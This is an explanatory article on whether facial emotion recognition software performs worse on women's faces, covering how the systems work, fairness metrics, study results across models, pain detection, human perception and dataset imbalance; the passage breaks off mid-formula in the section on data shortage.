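# Facial emotion recognition on women's faces: is it less accurate, and why?

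## How emotion recognition from faces works and how a gender gap is measured

Facial emotion recognition software assigns an emotion or expression label to a face in a photograph or video. Many papers call the task facial expression recognition, or FER. Most systems choose one label from a fixed list of six emotions that the psychologist Paul Ekman treated as basic (anger, disgust, fear, happiness, sadness and surprise), usually with "neutral" as a seventh option. Developers have applied the software to driver monitoring, pain assessment, online teaching, social robots and market research.

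A common claim is that emotion recognition systems work less well on women's faces. Researchers have offered several explanations. The training pictures may include too few women, or too few angry women. The people who label the pictures may read the same facial movement differently on a man and on a woman. Women's faces may resemble one another more than men's do, or beards, make-up and hair may affect the result. Judging these explanations requires knowing how the software processes a photograph and how the gender gap is measured. The gap is the difference in a system's accuracy between faces labelled male and faces labelled female, and both its size and its direction can depend on the formula used.

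### From photograph to label

A detector first scans the picture and draws a box around each face. The same program or a second one marks landmarks such as the eyes, the tip of the nose and the corners of the mouth. The software then rotates, scales and crops the picture so that the landmarks fall in roughly the same place every time. This alignment removes differences in head tilt and distance from the camera, which would otherwise interfere with the later stages.

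Errors can occur even in face detection. Domnich and Anbarjafari (2021), in *Responsible AI*, compared neural networks on videos of 50 people showing emotions. Their first detector, a standard one, could not extract the faces of people with dark skin, even after they adjusted the contrast, so they had to switch to a more advanced one. A face that the detector misses never reaches the classifier, so it is left out of the accuracy figures unless researchers count it as an error.

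The next step, feature extraction, turns the aligned picture into numbers that carry information about expression. Until about 2013, researchers designed these measurements by hand. Gabor filters, for example, respond to edges and ripples of a particular width and orientation, such as the crease beside a smiling mouth. Local binary patterns compare each pixel with its neighbours, record each result as 0 or 1, and count how often each pattern occurs. A general-purpose classifier then learned which measurements went with which expression.

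Faces can also be described by action units, which are coded movements of particular facial muscles. AU12, for example, is the raising of the lip corners. Action units come from the Facial Action Coding System, which Ekman and Wallace Friesen published in 1978. Trained people can code them by eye, and software can now detect them. An action unit does not name an emotion, and inferring from AU12 that a person is happy is a further step. Researchers can therefore use action units to compare men and women who make the same movement but receive different emotion labels.

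Current systems learn their own features from labelled examples. In a typical set-up, Xu, White and colleagues (2020, *Investigating Bias and Fairness in Facial Expression Recognition*) aligned and cropped each face, shrank it to 100 by 100 pixels and fed it to ResNet-18, a convolutional neural network with 18 layers. Such a network passes the image through successive layers of small filters, whose values are learned in training. ResNet-18 reduces each face to 512 numbers, and a final layer converts these into seven probabilities, one per expression. The system labels the face with the most probable expression.

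During training, the penalty for each picture is −log p, where p is the probability the network gave to the correct label. The penalty is almost zero when p is near 1 and large when p is near 0. Training adjusts the filters to lower the average penalty over all the pictures, so an expression or a group with many pictures has more influence on the filters than one with few. Xu and colleagues also trained a version with data augmentation, meaning that they added randomly cropped, slightly rotated, mirrored and contrast-adjusted copies of the training pictures.

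The architectures have changed since then, though the order of the steps is still broadly the same. Georgiou, Psiris and colleagues (2026), in *Facial Expression Recognition in the Deep Learning Era*, reviewed 167 studies and found convolutional designs in 73% of those published up to 2022, but in only about a third of the later ones. Transformers, which directly relate distant parts of the face to each other, account for much of the rest. Some recent systems match a face against written descriptions of expressions, in a few cases without training on expression labels.

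### What the labels record

Every accuracy figure depends on the labels in the test set, which come from two main kinds of source. In laboratory datasets, researchers usually ask people to pose an expression or show them something meant to provoke one. JAFFE, an early and widely used laboratory dataset, contains 213 pictures of ten Japanese women, so it can't be used to measure a gender gap. Other datasets consist of pictures from the web, which annotators label by looking at them. AffectNet has about a million pictures, about 400,000 of them labelled by hand, and RAF-DB has about 30,000, labelled by crowd workers.

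Georgiou and colleagues report that two annotators labelling the same AffectNet picture chose the same expression only 60.7% of the time. The best systems in their survey reach about 68% accuracy on AffectNet and about 92.6% on RAF-DB. Systems also lose accuracy when tested on a dataset they weren't trained on. One model scored 92.2% on RAF-DB after training on RAF-DB, but 76.2% on the same pictures after training on AffectNet. So a network partly learns the peculiarities of its training pictures and the habits of the people who labelled them.

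Psychologists disagree about whether a facial expression reveals what a person feels. On the classical view, which *When You're Smiling* (2023) sets out, each emotion has a core facial configuration, and departures from it come from culture or from people's efforts to control what they show. Critics reply that the departures are too large to be explained this way. In *Professional actors demonstrate variability, not stereotypical expressions, when portraying emotional states* (2021), actors posed in response to detailed scenarios. Of 13 emotion categories, only fear, happiness and surprise had facial movements that were at least moderately reliable and specific. *Emotion Perception in Hadza Hunter-Gatherers* (2020) found little evidence of universal emotion perception in a community in northern Tanzania.

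*How emotion is experienced and expressed in multiple cultures* (2024) provides evidence on the other side. It uses 45,231 videos of people's reactions in North America, Europe and Japan, and describes 12 dimensions of facial expression that distinguish one emotional experience from another. Straulino, Scarpazza and Sartori (2023), in *What is missing in the study of emotion expression?*, consider the question unresolved and argue for studying the whole body, in motion and in context.

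Accuracy figures for software measure agreement with labels, so they do not settle this dispute. A system that scores 90% on web pictures matched the annotators' labels nine times in ten, but nobody asked the people in the pictures how they felt. If annotators wrongly see less anger in women's faces than in men's, a system can score 100% by repeating their error.

### How datasets assign gender

Measuring a gender gap also requires a gender label for each face, which most expression datasets don't include. RAF-DB is an exception because its annotators marked each person as male, female or unsure. Xu and colleagues left out the unsure cases. More often, researchers run a separate gender classifier on the images and use its predictions as labels.

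Dominguez-Catena, Paternain and colleagues (2025), in *Biased Heritage*, took their gender labels from FairFace, a model that estimates gender, race and age from a face. FairFace allows only two genders, and the paper reports its gender accuracy as 92.0%. Dominguez-Catena and colleagues note that the labels describe how a face looks to an observer, and that self-reported gender would be better. An international standard cited in *Understanding Fairness of Gender Classification Algorithms Across Gender-Race Groups* (2020) defines gender by social, cultural or behavioural factors and sex by biological ones. A classifier can't directly observe either set of factors in a photograph.

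The measured share of women in a dataset seems to depend a good deal on the classifier used. FairFace classified 142,931 people in the AffectNet training pictures as women and 139,922 as men, almost an even split. *Faces of Fairness* (Hosseini, Fard and Mahoor, 2025) used another classifier, DeepFace, on four pooled datasets, including AffectNet, and found that women made up only 37.8% of the pictures. The two results are hard to reconcile because AffectNet supplies around two thirds of that pool. If FairFace was right about AffectNet, only about one in ten of the remaining pictures could show a woman. Yet the human labels in RAF-DB, which is part of the remainder, put women at 56.3% of the test pictures. Most likely the two classifiers label many of the same faces differently.

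Hosseini and colleagues argue that such errors do not spoil comparisons between datasets or models, because one classifier labels everything and its errors affect all groups equally. This is a strong assumption. Even random errors shrink a gap. If a classifier puts 8% of each group into the other, and the groups are the same size, a true gap of 5 percentage points will show up as 4.2. Errors that are not random could distort the results more. If the classifier tends to label women with short hair as men, the "female" group will contain too many women with long hair, and the measured gender gap will partly reflect hairstyle.

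### The measures and their formulas

Let Y be the expression label in the test set, Ŷ the label the system gives, and G the gender label, either f or m. There are C possible expressions. Overall accuracy for a group g is the share of its pictures on which the two expression labels agree:

Overall accuracy(g) = P(Ŷ = Y | G = g)

A second quantity, the detection rate, looks at one expression c at a time. It is the share of pictures with that label which the system gets right:

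D(c, g) = P(Ŷ = c | Y = c, G = g)

Class-wise accuracy is the plain average of the detection rates, so that common expressions do not dominate:

Class-wise accuracy(g) = (1/C) × the sum of D(c, g) over all expressions c

Overall accuracy is an average of the same detection rates, but it weights each one by how common the expression is in that group:

Overall accuracy(g) = the sum of P(Y = c | G = g) × D(c, g) over all expressions c

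Two groups with identical detection rates can therefore have different overall accuracy if they show different expressions.

Equal opportunity is the fairness test that an expression, when present, is detected equally often in both groups:

D(c, f) = D(c, m) for every expression c

Equalised odds is stricter and covers the mistakes as well. For every true expression c and every possible output k, it requires

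P(Ŷ = k | Y = c, G = f) = P(Ŷ = k | Y = c, G = m)

Suppose a system recognises 70% of angry women and 70% of angry men, but labels the remaining women sad and the remaining men disgusted. It passes equal opportunity for anger but fails equalised odds. Hosseini and colleagues add a less common test, treatment equality, which compares the ratio of missed cases to false alarms in the two groups.

Demographic parity ignores the true label and requires that the system give each label to the same share of each group:

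P(Ŷ = c | G = f) = P(Ŷ = c | G = m) for every expression c

Demographic parity is an odd requirement for emotion recognition, because a perfect system will fail it if a larger share of the women than of the men in a test set are smiling. Dominguez-Catena and colleagues warn that the terminology is also unreliable. Some papers use "demographic parity" to mean equal accuracy between groups, which is a different test. *The Effect of Model Compression on Fairness in Facial Expression Recognition* (2022) calls that test "overall accuracy equality", which is clearer. Dominguez-Catena and colleagues compute demographic parity after giving every true expression equal weight, which removes the effect of one group smiling more than the other.

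Papers also differ in how they combine seven comparisons into one number. Xu and colleagues add up the detection rates for each gender and divide the smaller total by the larger, so 100% means no gap. Dominguez-Catena and colleagues average the absolute gaps across expressions. Hosseini and colleagues report only the largest gap. If a system detects anger 10 points less often in women than in men and sadness 10 points more often, with no other differences, the first method gives 100% because the two gaps cancel. The second gives 2.9 points and the third gives 10. All three are versions of equal opportunity, but their results can make the same system look very different.

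### A worked example: who is smiling?

The RAF-DB test set shows how much the mix of expressions can matter. Xu and colleagues list its 2,876 pictures by expression and gender, and report how often their basic network with data augmentation recognised each expression across everyone. The table applies these rates to both men and women, as if the network recognised each expression equally well in both groups.

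| Expression | Detection rate, both groups | Men | Men correct | Women | Women correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surprise | 82.8% | 138 | 114.3 | 159 | 131.7 |
| Fear | 54.4% | 43 | 23.4 | 36 | 19.6 |
| Disgust | 51.6% | 69 | 35.6 | 89 | 45.9 |
| Happy | 93.6% | 429 | 401.5 | 712 | 666.4 |
| Sad | 73.1% | 147 | 107.5 | 239 | 174.7 |
| Anger | 73.8% | 119 | 87.8 | 45 | 33.2 |
| Neutral | 87.6% | 312 | 273.3 | 339 | 297.0 |
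| Total | | 1,257 | 1,043.4 | 1,619 | 1,368.5 |

Overall accuracy is 84.5% for women and 83.0% for men, a gap of 1.5 points, even though the system treats the two groups identically by construction. The gap arises because 44% of the women are smiling, against 34% of the men, and smiles are the easiest expression to recognise. Class-wise accuracy is 73.8% for both groups, and equal opportunity holds exactly.

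The same arithmetic can hide a real gap. If the system were 1.5 points less accurate on women for every expression, its overall accuracy on women's faces would fall to 83.0% and match its accuracy on men's. A paper that reported only overall accuracy would then show no difference, even though the system would mislabel any given expression more often on a woman's face than on a man's.

Class-wise accuracy has its own weakness, because it depends heavily on rare expressions. The test set contains 36 fearful women and 45 angry ones. One extra mistake on a fearful woman lowers the women's class-wise accuracy by 0.4 points, about twenty times as much as one extra mistake on a smiling woman. Given the counts and rates above, and assuming the pictures are independent, the standard error of the gap in class-wise accuracy is about 2.5 points. A gap would have to be close to 5 points for chance to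 be an unlikely explanation, and the gap Xu and colleagues measured with this network was under 2. Many claims about gender in this field are about differences of roughly this size, so the number of pictures behind each figure matters as much as the figure itself.

### Face matching is a different task

Much of the research on gender and faces concerns face matching, in which software decides whether two photographs show the same person. Phone unlocking and passport gates use it. Papers usually call it face recognition or face verification. It is easy to confuse with emotion recognition because both tasks start by detecting and aligning the face and often use the same kinds of network.

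The output is different. A face-matching system turns each photograph into a list of numbers, computes a similarity score s for the pair, and accepts the pair as one person if the score reaches a threshold t. It can go wrong in two ways. *Fairness on Synthetic Visual and Thermal Mask Images* (2022) describes them as accepting an impostor as the genuine user and rejecting the genuine user as an impostor. The usual names are false match and false non-match:

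False match rate = P(s ≥ t | two different people)

False non-match rate = P(s < t | the same person)

Raising the threshold reduces false matches and increases false non-matches. *The Impact of Balancing Real and Synthetic Data on Accuracy and Fairness* (2024) explains that equalised odds here means both error rates are the same for every group. Albiero, Krishnapriya and colleagues (2020), in *Analysis of Gender Inequality In Face Recognition Accuracy*, found that women fare worse on both error rates in face matching, because pictures of two different women tend to score higher than pictures of two different men, and two pictures of the same woman tend to score lower than two of the same man.

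A face-matching system must tell women apart regardless of their expressions, and it makes a false match when it mistakes one for another. Emotion recognition has no equivalent error, because its task is to read a woman's expression regardless of who she is. A trait that makes two women hard to tell apart might not make their smiles any harder to recognise, so a gender gap in face matching is at most indirect evidence of one in emotion recognition.

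## Do the systems do worse on women?

Studies that test emotion recognition software on both men's and women's faces give more direct evidence than studies of face matching. Some people conclude from them that the software works less well on women, while others see no general gap, only differences that depend on the model, the pictures and the expression. If the software were generally worse on women, most models would score lower on women's faces in most tests, whereas without a general gap, the sex with the lower scores should vary from test to test.

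The results so far are consistent with there being no general gap. Overall accuracy usually differs by a few percentage points, and it is higher for women about as often as for men. But the differences for single expressions can be much larger, and they are the best evidence that the systems sometimes do worse on women.

### A small gap that changes direction

Xu and colleagues trained three kinds of network on 11,512 pictures from RAF-DB, each with and without data augmentation, and tested them on the 2,876 pictures in the worked example above. The baseline is a plain ResNet-18, and the "attribute-aware" and "disentangled" networks are meant to be fairer. The table gives the class-wise accuracy for each gender and the fairness ratio, which is the lower accuracy divided by the higher one.

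| Network | Augmentation | Men | Women | Men minus women | Fairness ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | No | 65.3% | 63.5% | +1.8 | 97.3% |
| Attribute-aware | No | 67.4% | 64.9% | +2.5 | 96.3% |
| Disentangled | No | 62.5% | 61.0% | +1.5 | 97.5% |
| Baseline | Yes | 72.3% | 74.1% | −1.8 | 97.6% |
| Attribute-aware | Yes | 73.7% | 74.1% | −0.4 | 99.5% |
| Disentangled | Yes | 74.2% | 74.4% | −0.2 | 99.7% |

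Every network did better on men without augmentation but better on women with it. Augmentation has no obvious connection with gender, but it raised the baseline's accuracy by 10.6 points on women and 7.0 points on men, which was enough to reverse the gap.

The fairness ratio doesn't show which group is ahead. The baseline's ratio barely moved, from 97.3% to 97.6%, when augmentation reversed the gender gap. A reader could take a ratio of about 97% to mean that women score about 3% lower. That is roughly right for the baseline without augmentation, but with augmentation, women score higher. *Whose Face Is It Anyway?* (Hallmen, Kampa and André, 2026) cites the study for accuracy gaps across gender, race and skin tone but doesn't mention that the gender gap went both ways.

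### Two attempts to make the network fairer

The attribute-aware network takes the person's gender, race and age as extra input. A small added layer turns these attributes into 512 numbers, which the network adds to the 512 it has computed from the face before it chooses an expression. In principle, it can then learn that the same lines around the mouth mean different things on a young face and an old one. But someone has to supply every new person's gender, race and age.

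The disentangled network does the opposite and tries to remove information about gender, race and age from the 512 numbers. Xu and colleagues attached side branches that predict these attributes from the numbers, and then trained the network with a "confusion" penalty. For gender, where the branch gives probabilities p(f) and p(m), the penalty is

Confusion penalty = −½ log p(f) − ½ log p(m)

With natural logarithms, the penalty is 0.69 when the branch gives each gender a probability of 0.5, which is its lowest possible value. It rises to 1.20 when the branch is 90% sure. The network can lower the penalty by making its 512 numbers uninformative about gender. It could also do so by letting the branch become useless, so that it answers 50–50 for every face. An ordinary prediction penalty works against this by training the branch to get the gender right if the numbers allow it. The full penalty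 is

Total = expression penalty + attribute penalty + α × confusion penalty

where α sets the weight of the confusion term. The expression penalty ensures that the numbers still carry information about the expression. Once trained, the network needs no attribute labels for new faces, which makes it easier to use in practice.

Xu and colleagues conclude that the disentangled network is the best of the three at reducing bias, but the evidence for gender is thin. The ratio rose from 97.6% to 99.7% as the gap shrank from 1.8 points to 0.2. Women were already ahead, and the gap narrowed mainly because men's accuracy rose by 1.9 points. Without augmentation, the attribute-aware network had a wider gender gap than the baseline. Xu and colleagues say that the benefits were less pronounced for gender than for groups with very uneven numbers of pictures, such as combinations of gender and race.

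Xu and colleagues warn that results for those smaller groups are likely to be unstable. Without augmentation, the baseline scored 77.0% on African-American men and 61.6% on African-American women. With augmentation, it scored 66.4% on the men and 87.6% on the women, so a 15-point gap in men's favour became a 21-point gap in women's favour. Mirroring and cropping pictures probably didn't cause such a large change. The test set has only 204 African-American faces, of which five are labelled "fear" and six "disgust", yet each of these expressions counts for a seventh of class-wise accuracy.

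### How much of this could be chance?

Anger shows how large the problem is. The RAF-DB test set contains 45 angry women and 119 angry men, and the baseline with augmentation recognised 73.8% of angry faces overall. If a network's true detection rate is p and the test has n pictures, the measured rate will usually fall within this distance of p:

95% margin = 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

The margin of error is about 13 points for the 45 women, so a measured rate of 74% would be compatible with a true rate from about 61% to 87%. The margin is about 8 points for the 119 men and about 15 for the difference between the two groups. If a network recognised anger 10 points less often in women, this test would usually fail to establish it. Reducing the margin for the difference to 5 points would take about 600 angry women and 600 angry men.

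The formula also assumes that every picture is independent and leaves out the somewhat different results a network can give when trained twice on the same pictures, so the real uncertainty is larger. The baseline's overall gap of 1.8 points is also too small to rule out chance, as the worked example showed.

Xu and colleagues ran a second experiment with far more pictures, using CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs labelled for smiling, gender and age. Its test set has 12,246 pictures of women and 7,714 of men. The networks only had to decide whether each person was smiling. The baseline scored 93.5% on women and 91.8% on men. With augmentation, it scored 93.6% on women and 91.2% on men. All six networks did better on women, by 1.6 to 2.4 percentage points.

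Chance would rarely produce a difference above 0.8 points in a test of this size if the pictures were independent. They are not entirely independent, because CelebA has about 20 pictures of each celebrity, but the gap is probably real. So the best-supported overall gender gap in Xu and colleagues' work favours women. It concerns only smiles, though, and a system might recognise women's smiles well but their anger poorly.

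### Larger gaps for happiness and anger

Hosseini and colleagues report results for each expression. They trained seven models on a combination of four web datasets and tested them on 22,858 pictures. Of these models, MobileNet, ResNet and XceptionNet are convolutional networks, and ViT is a transformer. CLIP is a general-purpose model that links pictures with text. POSTER and CEPrompt are specialised for expressions, and CEPrompt also uses text prompts. The table gives the difference in detection rate between men and women, in percentage points.

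| Model | Neutral | Happy | Sad | Surprise | Fear | Disgust | Anger |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MobileNet | 1.8 | 11.8 | 4.4 | 4.4 | 1.1 | 7.7 | 4.6 |
| ResNet | 1.2 | 9.5 | 0.4 | 4.5 | 3.8 | 2.2 | 9.0 |
| XceptionNet | 1.2 | 10.9 | 0.8 | 4.9 | 2.6 | 9.0 | 8.5 |
| ViT | 4.3 | 11.9 | 7.1 | 8.3 | 3.6 | 5.5 | 11.0 |
| CLIP | 2.8 | 9.0 | 2.8 | 7.9 | 7.4 | 7.4 | 15.4 |
| POSTER | 1.6 | 7.8 | 1.4 | 8.9 | 10.2 | 6.0 | 11.6 |
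| CEPrompt | 5.3 | 6.8 | 1.7 | 5.9 | 8.5 | 7.2 | 11.6 |

Each model's largest gap is between 9.5 and 15.4 points, on happiness for MobileNet, ResNet, XceptionNet and ViT, and on anger for CLIP, POSTER and CEPrompt. Chance is unlikely to explain gaps this large. If the test pictures have the same mix as the four datasets overall, they include about 4,600 smiling women and 5,000 smiling men, and chance would rarely produce a gap above 1.5 points. For anger, with perhaps 320 women and 1,500 men, chance would rarely produce a gap above about 6 points.

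Hosseini and colleagues report the size of each gap but not its direction, so MobileNet's 11.8 points could mean that it recognises more of women's smiles or more of men's. A reasonable guess is that the systems recognise happiness better in women and anger better in men, since the datasets contain many smiling women and few angry ones, but the published figures can't confirm it. If so, the two gaps would partly cancel in an average.

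More accurate models were not consistently fairer. POSTER had the highest average accuracy, at 62.4%, but its gender gaps averaged 6.7 points. ResNet had the smallest average gap, 4.3 points, with an average accuracy of only 54.7%. CLIP had the lowest accuracy and the largest single gender gap, possibly in part because it was briefly fine-tuned rather than fully trained. On the same measure, every model's largest gap by race, between 19.2 and 27.3 points, was wider than its largest gap by gender.

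A test at the University of Jena, described in the university's *The gender view of AI*, gives some support to the guess about smiles. Researchers studied two existing models, HSEmotion-7 and ResidualMaskNet, using recordings of 36 healthy volunteers who posed expressions on request and 3D scans of 36 patients with paralysis on one side of the face. The response for "happy" was stronger on average for women, and the response for "disgusted" was weaker for men.

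These are response strengths, not accuracy figures. A stronger "happy" response makes a model more likely to recognise a smiling woman, but also more likely to label a woman "happy" when she is not. This is the most persuasive reason to think women can be worse off even where average accuracy is equal. A driver-monitoring system that recognises all women's smiles but misses their anger could score well on a test set full of smiles. Whether that is worse service overall depends on what the system is for, which an average over seven expressions does not take into account.

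Commercial products may behave differently from research models, but several well-known audits don't establish whether they recognise emotion less accurately on women's faces. Xu and colleagues describe a study in which Rhue ran two commercial systems, Face++ and Microsoft's Face API, on 400 photographs of NBA basketball players. Both systems gave African-American players more negative emotion scores, however much they smiled, but all the players were men, so the study couldn't test for a gender gap. Among the earlier work that Hallmen and colleagues list, *Age Bias in Emotion Detection* (2021) compared age groups on four commercial systems. *Gender Shades* (2018) compared men and women on three commercial systems, but it tested how well they classified a person's gender, not how well they recognised emotion.

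### Tools that detect facial movements

In *Female, white, 27?*, Pahl, Rieger and colleagues (2022) tested two openly available tools, mainly on action units. OpenFace 2.0 is a popular open-source toolkit, and NISL2020 is a network that came second in the action-unit part of a 2020 competition. Where the datasets did not state gender, four raters judged it from appearance and disagreed about only one person.

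Pahl and colleagues measured performance with the F1-score, which runs from 0 to 1:

F1 = TP / (TP + ½(FP + FN))

Here TP is the number of correct detections, FP the number of false alarms and FN the number of missed movements.

| Action unit | OpenFace, men | OpenFace, women | NISL2020, men | NISL2020, women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AU1, inner brow raised | 0.547 | 0.367 | – | – |
| AU2, outer brow raised | 0.139 | 0.136 | – | – |
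| AU4, brow lowered | 0.371 | 0.319 | 0.312 | 0.294 |
| AU6, cheek raised | 0.471 | 0.421 | 0.632 | 0.753 |
| AU12, lip corners raised | 0.473 | 0.508 | 0.696 | 0.796 |
| Average | 0.400 | 0.350 | 0.547 | 0.614 |

OpenFace did better on men and NISL2020 did better on women. The tools were tested on different data, so scores can be compared between men and women within each tool, but not between tools. Both tools did better on women for AU12, the main movement in a smile, and better on men for AU4, which is typical of anger. Hosseini and colleagues' results may show a similar pattern.

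However, the F1-score also depends on how often a movement occurs. Suppose a tool detects 80% of smiles and raises a false alarm on 10% of the frames without one, for men and women alike. If women smile in half of their frames, its F1-score for women is 0.84. If men smile in a fifth of theirs, its F1-score for men is 0.73. This difference is larger than NISL2020's gap on AU12, even though the tool's error rates are the same for both groups. Some of the gaps in the table could therefore reflect how often men and women made each movement.

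The number of people is also small compared with the number of pictures. OpenFace's test used 455,768 video frames of only 73 women and 83 men. Thousands of frames of one person contain much the same information, so a few people with unusual faces or poor lighting can shift a group's score.

NISL2020 also assigns emotion labels, which Pahl and colleagues tested on CK+, a laboratory dataset of posed expressions. The average F1-score was 0.440 for the 81 women and 0.396 for the 37 men. Scores were much higher for women on anger (0.292 against 0.113) and sadness (0.333 against 0.187), and slightly higher for men on fear, happiness and surprise. The anger result is the opposite of what one would expect if software were always worse at recognising anger in women.

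On the same CK+ pictures, NISL2020 detected action units better in men, with an average score of 0.608 against 0.564 for women. In the main test it did better on women, and Pahl and colleagues suggest this was because women appeared in 53.5% of the frames in its training data. That would not explain why it did better on men in CK+.

In their gender comparison of NISL2020, Pahl and colleagues left out every frame in which the detector found no face. In one laboratory dataset, BP4D, the detector found a face in about 20% of the frames of African-American women and 7% of those of African-American men, compared with more than 98% of the frames of people of other ethnicities. The comparison is therefore weak evidence of how the whole system would perform on African-American people of either gender.

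### Pain detection

In pain detection, which is closely related to emotion recognition, algorithms did better on women than on men by one measure and worse by another. *Gender Fairness of Machine Learning Algorithms for Pain Detection* (Green, Shang and colleagues, 2025) used videos of 13 women and 12 men with shoulder pain. A frame counted as showing pain if a formula based on action units gave a score above zero, so the label records facial movement, not what the patient reported feeling.

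They trained a convolutional network, a ViT and two support vector machines, which are older classifiers that work from hand-designed features. The rates in the table are calculated from their published counts of correct and incorrect decisions for each gender.

| Model | Pain detected, men | Pain detected, women | False alarms, men | False alarms, women | Overall accuracy, men | Overall accuracy, women |
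|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional network | 85.5% | 93.5% | 1.7% | 3.4% | 96.9% | 95.9% |
| ViT | 94.8% | 97.4% | 1.3% | 2.0% | 98.3% | 97.9% |
| Linear support vector machine | 83.0% | 90.6% | 3.0% | 3.9% | 95.3% | 94.8% |
| Non-linear support vector machine | 81.4% | 90.5% | 0.7% | 1.0% | 97.3% | 97.0% |

All four models detected pain more often in women, by 2.7 to 9.1 points, but had slightly lower overall accuracy on women. This was partly because they raised more false alarms on women's faces. It was also because women showed pain in 23% of their test frames, compared with 11% for men, and frames with pain were harder for the models to classify than frames without it. Class-wise accuracy, which gives pain and no pain equal weight, was higher for women in every model, by 1.0 to 4.4 points.

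A paper could accurately report these results as showing that the models are less accurate on women, or that they are more accurate. For a patient who cannot speak, missed pain is probably the more serious error, and the models made it more often with men. More false alarms could still harm women if they led to unnecessary treatment or made staff trust the system less.

The results are weak evidence about new patients, because frames of the same 25 people appeared in both the training and the test data. A model could partly learn how each of them looks in pain. Green and colleagues also added synthetic pain pictures to balance the two classes, which left 27,384 training pictures of women and 20,630 of men. The higher detection rate for women might come from this step, from the particular people in the videos or from something more general, and we can't tell which from this experiment.

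### Children's faces

Hallmen and colleagues tested five models, all trained on AffectNet, on four sets of children's pictures. In one set, CAFE, which has 1,192 pictures of children aged two to eight, average accuracy was 69% for faces with closed mouths and 46% for those with open mouths. The models often mistook a dropped jaw for surprise. They were also less accurate on South Asian children (53%) than on White children (61%), although the set included only ten South Asian children.

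Gender was not among the traits that lowered accuracy. Hallmen and colleagues give no separate figures for girls and boys, so the size of any remaining difference is unknown. Their main tests used the child, not the picture, as the unit of analysis, so several pictures of one child did not count as independent evidence. With about 150 children in CAFE, such a test would probably detect a gender gap as large as the open-mouth effect, but it could easily miss one of 2 or 3 points. The result is therefore evidence only against a large gender gap in these models on children.

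### Are women's expressions harder for people to read?

If women's expressions were simply harder to read, people should have trouble with them too. Romano, Vosper and colleagues showed 61 people pictures of posed expressions for half a second each (*Validation of the P1vital® Faces Set for Use as Stimuli in Tests*, 2022). Some pictures came from a black-and-white set that Ekman and Friesen published in 1976, and others from a newer colour set. The researchers had digitally altered the pictures so that the expressions ranged from very faint to full strength, which is one reason accuracy was low.

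On the older set, people chose the right emotion for 57.8% of men's faces and 51.7% of women's. Kim, Seong and colleagues (2022) found a difference in the other direction in *Impact of face masks and sunglasses on emotion recognition in South Koreans*. They showed 39 students pictures of six men and six women posing seven expressions, with each face uncovered, with a mask and with sunglasses. Across all three versions, the students read women's faces more accurately (p = 0.02), though Kim and colleagues do not give the percentages for each sex. Neither study found that the effect depended on the observer's sex.

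Both studies used very few faces. Romano and colleagues chose four actors from each set for the six emotions, and only one of the four from the newer set was a man. Kim and colleagues chose twelve people whose expressions seemed relatively accurate. The statistical tests in both studies allow for differences between observers, but not between the people posing. The results would therefore probably hold for other observers looking at these particular faces, but they do not establish that people read women's faces in general better or worse than men's.

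Romano and colleagues also give accuracy for each expression except sadness, which no man posed in the older set:

| Expression | Older set, men | Older set, women | Newer set, men | Newer set, women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Happy | 67.1% | 66.2% | 84.1% | 80.7% |
| Fear | 57.1% | 43.3% | 49.5% | 57.4% |
| Anger | 54.9% | 39.3% | 67.9% | 53.6% |
| Disgust | 57.1% | 39.8% | 66.9% | 64.0% |
| Surprise | 53.4% | 64.2% | 72.5% | 67.7% |
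| Neutral | 77.1% | 74.0% | 62.3% | 83.1% |

In the newer set, recognition across the six expressions averages 67.2% for men's faces and 67.8% for women's, so the overall advantage for men's faces disappears. The gap reverses between the sets for fear, surprise and neutral faces, but not for anger, which people recognised more often on men's faces in both sets, by 16 points in the older and 14 in the newer. Romano and colleagues note that earlier research also found anger easier to recognise on men's faces. The anger gap matters for software too, because annotators who miss women's anger will leave it out of the labels.

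## The case for data imbalance, and what balancing the data does

A network learns what anger looks like from pictures labelled "angry", and in the large web datasets most of those pictures show men. Gender gaps in accuracy may therefore arise because the training data contain too few women, or too few women showing certain expressions. A dataset has representational imbalance if one gender has fewer pictures than the other, and stereotypical imbalance if an expression appears more often with one gender than with the other. Either can occur alone, so a dataset could be half women and still contain hardly any pictures of angry women.

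Experiments support part of this explanation. A shortage of angry women's faces in the training data makes a network much worse at recognising women's anger, but a shortage of women's faces in general seems to matter far less.

### What the datasets contain

Hosseini and colleagues counted pictures by expression and gender in four web datasets: AffectNet, ExpW, FER2013 and RAF-DB. Women made up 37.8% of the pictures. About 53% of the women's pictures showed happy faces and 4% showed angry ones, compared with about 35% and 11% of the men's. If the 404,755 pictures used to train their models had the same mix, about 26,700 showed angry men and only about 5,700 showed angry women.

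Two studies from the Public University of Navarre give comparable counts for single datasets. *Gender Stereotyping Impact in Facial Expression Recognition* (Dominguez-Catena, Paternain and Galar, 2022) uses FER+, a version of FER2013 with corrected labels. *Less can be more* (Dominguez-Catena, Paternain and colleagues, 2024) uses AffectNet. The table shows their counts alongside the pooled counts and the RAF-DB test pictures from the worked example above.

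| Dataset | Source of gender labels | Women among all faces | Women among happy faces | Women among angry faces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four datasets pooled | DeepFace | 37.8% | 48% | 17% |
| AffectNet, training set | FairFace | 50.5% | 59.5% | 28.1% |
| FER+ | FairFace | 50.1% | 61.3% | 36.3% |
| RAF-DB, test set | Human annotators | 56.3% | 62.4% | 27.4% |

Whether women are underrepresented overall depends on the dataset and on who or what assigned the gender labels. In RAF-DB, women are the majority. The evidence for stereotypical imbalance, where gender is linked to expression, is much more consistent than the evidence for representational imbalance. In every row, women's share of the happy faces is 6 to 11 percentage points above their overall share, and their share of the angry faces is 14 to 29 points below it.

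One way to put a single number on stereotypical imbalance is Cramér's V. For two genders and n pictures, it is

V = √(χ²/n)

χ² = the sum of (observed count − expected count)² / expected count

The sum runs over every combination of gender and expression, and the expected count is what the dataset would contain if gender and expression were unrelated. V is 0 if they are unrelated and 1 if every expression belongs entirely to one gender. AffectNet's V is 0.19. The same formula gives about 0.20 for the pooled counts and about 0.17 for the RAF-DB test set, so a dataset with a majority of women can still have this kind of imbalance.

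Laboratory datasets usually avoid the problem because researchers record each person making every expression. Web datasets depend on which pictures people upload and which ones a search returns. Some of the shortage may also come from annotators labeling the same facial movement differently on men and women, and collecting more pictures would not remove that part.

### How a shortage of women could lower accuracy

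If a share w of the training pictures show women, the average penalty that training works to lower is

Average penalty = w × women's average penalty + (1 − w) × men's average penalty

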